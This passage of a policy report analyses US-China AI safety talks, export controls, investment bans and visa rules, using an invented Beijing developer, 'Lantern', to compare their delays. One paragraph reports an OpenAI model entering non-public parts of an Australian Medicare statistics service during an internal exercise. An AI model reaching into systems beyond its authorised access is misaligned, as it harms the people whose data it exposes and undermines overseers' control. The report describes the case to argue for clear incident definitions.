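| November 2024: the leaders agree that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons | The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| May 2026, Beijing: the leaders agree to new talks on AI safety | Bloomberg reports China's travel approvals for AI staff |
| September 2026, Washington: the leaders set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel | The US proposes to ban investment in all Chinese AI developers, and China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
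| November 2026, Shenzhen: the leaders agree to keep humans in major military decisions | The US requires licences for renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies |

American negotiators kept AI safety separate from export controls. At talks in Manhattan four days before President Xi reached the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China wanted to reopen discussion of those controls but still agreed to the alert channel within the week.

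The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips on November 16, as President Trump left for Asia, and he met Xi in Shenzhen three days later. The Straits Times noted that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation, and that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. BigGo Finance's summary, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), also mentions an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what they are.

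These agreements are thin. The governments don't use the same name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council an "AI Dialogue". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public terms of the incident channel don't cover who staffs it, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after a warning. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary didn't mention this.

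A real case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported that November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia is an American ally, but if an American model did the same to a Chinese health service, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a breach with no known theft of patient records. If they said nothing and Chinese technicians found the intrusion themselves, Beijing might take it for an American attack.

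Controls don't seem to have stopped the governments from talking, but the evidence can't show how much more they would have agreed on without them. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 had no second round until new talks began in 2026, though the change of president may explain the gap just as well as chip policy does. Washington's reluctance may be as great an obstacle as China's resentment. In September Trump said he was wary of adding guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

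The talks are also vulnerable to trade disputes. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury negotiates the incident channel and also runs the outbound investment programme, so the same officials can easily trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. This overlap also means the safety talks could collapse if the tariff truce does. The truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

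### When safety work helps a rival

Some officials would welcome less cooperation, because safety research can make models stronger. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make models follow human wishes, but it also made the models far more useful as products.

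Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival:

- The research may push forward what AI can do everywhere, including dangerous abilities.
- The rival may gain more from it than the leader does.
- Partners may expose secrets. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to contain some knowledge of how to build one.
- A partner may use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will run.

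The size of the second risk depends on the method. Suppose a joint project taught Chinese developers a technique that made their training 10% more efficient, and American developers already had it. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency used throughout this report, China would catch up by 12 × ln(1.1) / ln(6), or about 0.6 months. That is small compared with a lag of seven or eight months, and worth accepting for a useful safety result, though a dozen such projects would erase most of the lag. If the technique were new to both sides, the gap wouldn't change.

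Former American officials argue that safety talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement) and shared protocols (common procedures for safety work) may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. Both can be useful without either side revealing how it trains its models. The researchers cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

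By this standard, only some of the testing methods that Bessent wants to exchange are safe to share. A procedure for deciding when a model is ready for release is safe because it is close to a protocol, but the questions in a test for biological or nuclear weapons knowledge are not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, which would exclude such tests.

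### Whether controls help or harm bargaining

Supporters of controls argue that a larger lead lets American developers be careful. If each new model needs three months of safety testing before release, testing uses up 43% of a seven-month lead. If stopping chip smuggling added three months to the lead, as the earlier estimate suggests, testing would use 30%. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

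The argument depends on American companies using the extra time for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete more closely with each other than with any Chinese company, and a developer that delays a model by three months may lose customers to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. Chip controls can therefore allow more caution only if American companies agree to use the time for safety or the law requires them to.

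Washington could also offer to relax controls in return for Chinese commitments on testing or incident reports. It hasn't done so, since Greer kept chips out of the talks. The offer may be less attractive to China than it looks, because Chinese companies have ordered few H200s even though Washington permits the sales. Bessent attributes the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chip industry.

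Rented chips are a better offer than delivered ones because Washington can still cut off access if China breaks its promise. A bargain might let named Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad if they let agreed inspectors check how they test their models.

Critics reply that controls feed a race. A country that expects to lose access to foreign technology has reason to hurry, to see every delay for safety as helping its opponent, and to keep its own methods secret. China's tightening of its own controls on people, money and technology in 2026 fits this account. But most of these measures also have domestic causes, and China's drive for technological self-reliance is older than the 2022 chip controls. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi still urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges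 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Controls had not led Xi to give up on cooperation, at least in public. However, a trailing country also has reason to favour joint rules because they may slow the country ahead.

Both arguments may be right. Controls plausibly both allow more time for safety work and make agreements harder to reach. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on whether anyone uses the time. So far, there is little evidence that controls have greatly improved safety or greatly harmed diplomacy.

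### Exemptions for safety research

Governments can reduce the harm to cooperation with carve-outs, which exempt certain people or activities from a rule. Several existing exemptions already protect safety research, although none of them mentions it:

- American export rules don't restrict published information or most university research that researchers intend to publish.
- A Commerce Department exemption, introduced in 2020 after the Huawei listing and later widened, lets American companies share some technology with blacklisted firms while they write technical standards together. A standards body that drafted a common test for AI models could probably use it.
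- The 2020 proclamation on Chinese graduate students exempts people in fields that don't contribute to China's military-civil fusion, and those whose entry serves the national interest.
- The outbound investment programme can exempt individual deals in the national interest, which could include a joint safety laboratory.
- US sanctions officials clarified in 2004 that peer review and ordinary copyediting are allowed, according to Caixin Global, but they left open whether an American may rewrite or co-author a paper with a sanctioned party.

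Visas are the weakest part of this protection. A consular officer who may know nothing about AI safety decides each student's case, and the applicant can't be sure in advance that an exemption applies. China has no known exemption from its travel approval requirements.

An exemption for "safety researchers" would be hard to write, because someone who studies how to make a model obey its instructions may be working to make it more capable a month later. Exempting projects instead would work better. The two governments could publish a short list of projects, beginning with verification, test procedures and the definition of an incident, and require participants to publish everything they produce. The results would then need no export licence. Each government would still have to give the named participants visas or travel permission valid for the whole project.

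Fifty people from each country meeting for a week, twice a year, would hardly change where either country's researchers work, and a week's visit passes on far less tacit knowledge than a doctorate. Intelligence officers could still get onto the list, as they could onto any delegation, and China would consider some useful researchers too valuable to let travel. Holding the meetings in Singapore or Geneva would avoid the need for American visas, so attendance would then depend on which researchers China let travel.

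## Comparing the levers on one worked case

Officials can't tell whether a rule is worth the harm it does to safety cooperation unless they know how much it slows the target. Chip controls, investment bans and visa rules act on different inputs, but applying each to the same company lets us compare them in months of delay. The company here and several of its numbers are invented. Readers can replace any number they doubt and redo the calculation.

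### A start-up called Lantern

Lantern is an imaginary Beijing developer of large language models.

- Its budget is $900 million a year, of which up to 70%, or $630 million, can go on compute.
- It pays $21,000 a year (about $2.40 an hour) to use one H100-equivalent, so it can afford 30,000.
- It can find only 20,000. Smugglers brought 7,000 of those into China, or 35%, the same share as in the country as a whole.
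- It has 200 researchers and engineers. Ten senior researchers do half of the research.

Lantern's budget is realistic, at about one and a half times the $297 million that MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of 2026 (卜 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*). The 70% share is based on Zhipu's spending. According to China Innovation Watch, Zhipu spent about that much of its research budget on computing power in early 2025. The chip price and the staff figures are assumptions.

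Lantern rents its chips, as MiniMax does, and may never have dealt with a smuggler. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites financing filings that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

The calculation for each lever has two steps:

loss = share of the input the rule touches × part not replaced × part not leaked

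months = −12 × ln(1 − loss) / ln(6)

The 6 is the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency used in earlier sections.

### Chips

If the United States stopped all smuggling and Lantern found no substitutes, Lantern would lose the 35% of its chips that the rule affects and be delayed by 2.9 months. The delay would be 1.4 months at the low end of Epoch AI's interval (19%) and 5.7 months at the high end (57%).

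New evidence could move the middle figure either way. Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of the chips missing from Megaspeed, according to Grunewald. Without Megaspeed, Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions shrinks from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. If its estimate of all smuggled chips fell in proportion, from 660,000 to about 400,000, the delay would be 1.9 months. The estimate would actually fall by less, because Epoch AI already allowed for the chance that some of Megaspeed's missing chips never reached China. But Grunewald also reports an allegation that one Megaspeed executive helped bring about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies.

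The result also depends on which total is used. ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute from the work its AI industry does, not from a chip count, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those rented abroad. Smuggled chips are 24% of that total, which gives 1.8 months.

The sixfold gain is an average. Ho and colleagues estimated yearly gains of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold for the three Llama families, though they doubt the 20-fold figure. At those rates, losing 35% of compute causes a delay of 3.2, 3.7 or 1.7 months, respectively.

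No government will stop all smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, notes that chips still get through although Washington has stepped up enforcement, and Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found several routes into China, including purchases by universities. A more realistic case assumes that enforcement stops half of the flow and that Lantern replaces a fifth of what it loses:

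0.35 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 14%, or 1.0 month

The one-fifth figure is a guess, but legal supply is tight. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale, about 6% of the smuggled stock. Chinese chips are another source. *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (刘, 2026) reports that MiniMax expects to bring a large cluster of them online soon.

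Lantern could also have rented the 7,000 chips in Malaysia. Under the November rule, it still could if it spread them over ten sites, each below the limit of about 760 H100s. If half the work could move this way and Lantern replaced a fifth of the rest, the delay would again be 1.0 month.

### Capital

Assume that American funds would have supplied 20% of Lantern's budget, or $180 million. This is a high estimate, since the CSET data suggested an American share of perhaps 9% across Chinese AI. Also assume that other investors replace three-quarters of the money, and that a tenth of the remaining quarter still arrives through exempt purchases such as listed shares.

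0.20 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the budget, or about $40 million

The three-quarters figure may be too low for a well-known company. Meituan's investment arm led a $2 billion round for Moonshot in May with China Mobile and CITIC Private Equity (The Next Web, *Moonshot AI's $20bn valuation seals one of China's fastest AI funding trajectories*, 2026). Moonshot raised over $3.5 billion more in July (Lv, *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, 2026).

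When chips are scarce, Lantern spends $420 million on the 20,000 chips it can find and has $210 million of its compute budget left over. Losing $40 million therefore doesn't reduce the number of chips it buys or cause any delay. The same would be true if nobody replaced any of the $180 million, because Lantern would still have $450 million for compute.

The result changes when money is scarce. Suppose sellers offer 40,000 chips at the same price, but Lantern can afford only 30,000. If it protects salaries and cuts the whole $40 million from compute, it has 6.4% fewer chips and falls 0.4 months behind. With no replacement and no leakage, it would lose 29% of its chips and fall 2.3 months behind.

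Many Chinese start-ups probably fall between these cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in written testimony that both export controls and limited capital hold them back.

Chip controls also hurt a developer that is short of money, because they raise prices. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Without that premium, Lantern's $630 million would buy 48,000 chips instead of 30,000. Having 18,000 fewer chips delays Lantern by 3.1 months, which is longer than the worst-case delay from the investment ban.

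### People

Suppose fast visas help American companies hire three of Lantern's ten senior researchers. The ten do half of Lantern's research, so the three account for 15% of it. Colleagues and new hires replace a third of that work, which leaves a 10% loss. The three no longer work for Lantern, so there is no leakage.

0.15 × 0.67 × 1 = 10% of research labour

Losing people doesn't reduce Lantern's computing power, so the second step has to be different. In Tadepalli's equation, the pace of progress depends on research labour raised to the power 0.55. Ten per cent less labour therefore slows progress by 5.6%, which puts Lantern 0.7 months behind after one year and 1.4 after two.

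This is the weakest estimate of the three, because nobody has measured how much of a laboratory's progress depends on three people, and economists disagree about how far computing power can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one model, compute and researchers substitute for each other easily, and Lantern still loses about 0.7 months a year. In the other, where compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, neither input can replace the other. Lantern then loses nothing if its progress is limited by experiments, and 1.2 months a year if it is limited by researchers.

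Historical evidence suggests the loss could be larger. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with wartime bombing of their facilities. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output four times as much as losing 10% of the facilities, and only the loss of scientists did lasting damage. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. If the same ratio held for Lantern, losing 10% of its researchers would set it back about 2.8 months, as much as losing all its smuggled chips. But AI research depends on expensive equipment far more than science did in the 1930s.

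Other talent rules would delay Lantern less. If China's travel approvals kept two of the three researchers at home, the delay would shrink to 0.2 months a year. Refusing visas to Chinese students could speed Lantern up. In the earlier example, refusing 100 students deprived China of ten returnees but kept 69 people at home. If Lantern had one fewer returnee and seven more home-trained researchers, all equally good, it would gain about 0.2 months a year. Inbound screening has no effect because Lantern owns no part of an American company.

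### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

Losing chips slows research as well as training, so a fair comparison with losing people has to include the slower research. The last column of the table adds a year of this effect, calculated with the same equation, and assumes that Lantern develops its own methods. A company that copies others would lose less in every row.

| Rule | Loss | Months at once | Months after a year |
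|---|---|---|---|
| End all smuggling | 35% of chips | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Stop half of it | 14% of chips | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Ban American investment, chips scarce | 4.5% of budget | 0 | 0 |
| Ban American investment, money scarce | 4.5% of budget (6.4% of chips) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Hire away three senior researchers | 10% of research labour | 0 | 0.7 |

*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla report, puts China's lag at four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine. An extra 1.8 months would be a noticeable addition to either estimate.

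Chip enforcement comes first in the table, and it stays first if smuggled chips are only 19% of the stock (0.9 months after a year) or if effective compute grows 20-fold a year (1.4 months). Three other changes would reverse the order:

- **Plenty of chips.** If sellers offer 40,000 chips, stopping half of the smuggling still leaves more than Lantern can afford. Enforcement then costs it nothing unless prices rise, and the investment ban moves ahead. A price rise of more than 7% would put chips first again.
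- **Indispensable researchers.** If the three who left had done more than 38% of the research, instead of 15%, losing them would cost more in the first year than losing 14% of the chips.
- **Chips that come back.** If Lantern replaced its missing chips after a year but not its researchers, the chip loss would leave it 0.8 months behind after two years, and the departures 1.4 months.

The smuggling figure has the widest range, but the ranking of the levers depends more on what Lantern lacks and whom it employs. Officials can learn something about both before they write a rule.

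Slowing Lantern would not necessarily slow China, since some of the dozens of other developers that Gul counts might hire Lantern's staff or take over its chips. China as a whole loses only when chips never reach the country or researchers leave it.

### What the months leave out

Two rules that cost Lantern the same delay can differ greatly in other ways.

| | Chip controls | Investment ban | Refusing student visas | Recruiting senior researchers |
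|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of effect | Within months; 90 days for existing rentals | At the next funding round | Years | Months, then grows |
| Can the government reverse it? | On paper, but buyers may not return | Mostly, if Beijing also allows the money in | Slowly, since students choose other countries | No |
| Cost to the country imposing it | Lost chip sales; strain on third countries | Lost returns and less information about Chinese companies | Loses most of the researchers it would have kept | Salaries and some risk of spying |
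| Ease of evasion | Moderate: smuggling, small rented sites | High: other investors, listed shares, moving abroad | High: study at home or in another country | Beijing can block departures |
| Enforcement staff | Many, in several countries | Few officials; investors do most checks | Many consular officers | Few |
| Cost to safety cooperation | Little contact lost, but more distrust | Small, except for joint laboratories | High | Low at first; Beijing may tighten travel |

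The entries are judgements, and the one on reversing chip controls has the best recent evidence. When Washington agreed to H200 sales, it took 25% of the price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had sold none because Beijing hadn't let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The same article puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at under 60%, down from over 95%. A government that imposes a chip control to bargain with may therefore have little to offer by lifting it.

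Technology could reduce the staff needed to enforce chip controls. Nvidia has built software that verifies where a chip is, and a House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to sources listed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). No equivalent exists for tracking the advice that comes with an investment or the knowledge a researcher carries.

A government facing a crisis in the next six months would choose chip controls, starting with rented chips. A government planning for ten years should worry more about talent, because its effects take longer to appear and are harder to undo. The investment ban costs little to run and does little harm to cooperation, so it is easier to justify even though its benefit is small.

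### A rich state and a small group

Other targets lack different things. A hypothetical Gulf state might have $20 billion to spend on AI but only 50 researchers and no chip factories. Banning investment in it would be useless, because it invests in other countries' companies and doesn't need outside money.

An export control imposed before a developer has any chips affects all the chips it needs. If Huawei supplies a tenth of them and a tenth of the rest get through despite the control, the developer is left without 81% of the chips it needs and is delayed by about 11 months.

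Now suppose the state has already received 87,000 H100-equivalents, as many as G42's American authorisation covers, but its 50 researchers can keep only 40,000 of them busy. Refusing the next shipment would not slow it for now. If Americans do half of its research and it can replace 40% of the labour it loses, a rule barring them from working there would cut its research labour by 30% and set it back 2.1 months a year. Controls on people therefore become the better lever once the chips arrive, and Washington has to set any conditions on the chips before delivery. G42 announced its own framework for protecting American AI hardware in February 2026, but a buyer's promise gives Washington less leverage than the power to refuse a shipment.

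None of these rules apply to a private group of ten people with 100 rented H100s. The group is far below the 760-chip limit, which in any case applies to Chinese customers, and its funding comes from donations that no investment rule covers. In a year its chips could complete about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, one-eightieth of a 10^26 run. By the formula, that gap puts the group about 29 months behind a developer that can afford the larger run.

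But the group can download an open-weight model and trail the frontier by only as much as the best of those models do, perhaps four to nine months. The group depends most on its people. If one engineer did half of the work and left, progress would slow by about a third, or 3.8 months a year. No export or investment rule can cause that. For groups like this, developers' decisions to publish weights and cloud companies' checks on their customers matter more than any of the levers compared here.

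### How the levers affect each other

The delays in the table are not additive. When Lantern is short of money and 40,000 chips are on offer, ending all smuggling leaves 26,000 chips and delays it by 1.0 month, while the investment ban alone delays it by 0.4 months. Together they delay it by 1.0 month, because Lantern can still afford 28,000 chips after the ban but can find only 26,000.

A chip shortage makes skilled engineers more valuable because they can get more out of the chips a company has. DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, a weakened Nvidia chip made for China, and redesigned its training to work around their slower connections, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Moonshot planned to spend its new funding on computing power and much better employee incentives, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new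 funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026).

Lantern has $210 million that it can't spend on compute. If that money raised its research labour by 10%, Lantern would recover about 0.6 months a year, roughly the time lost to the three departures. An investment ban would then do some harm even when chips are scarce, because it reduces the money for salaries. Recruiting Lantern's engineers also does more damage during a chip shortage than the table shows, because their skill makes up for the missing hardware.

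An investment ban can also weaken other rules by giving a company a reason to move abroad. MiniMax already has two large subsidiaries in Singapore, and the biggest dollar investor in its share offering was Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. If Lantern moved its headquarters to Singapore, American funds might be able to invest under the current rules. The company could argue that the limit on rented chips no longer applied to it, and Beijing would find it harder to stop any researchers who moved with it from leaving for California.

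Beijing's own rules now hinder such a move, so China's controls on companies and people help to enforce the American investment ban. They also stop American companies from hiring some of the researchers whose departure would slow Lantern most. If Beijing relaxed its rules, the American ban would be easier to evade and China's engineers would be easier to recruit.
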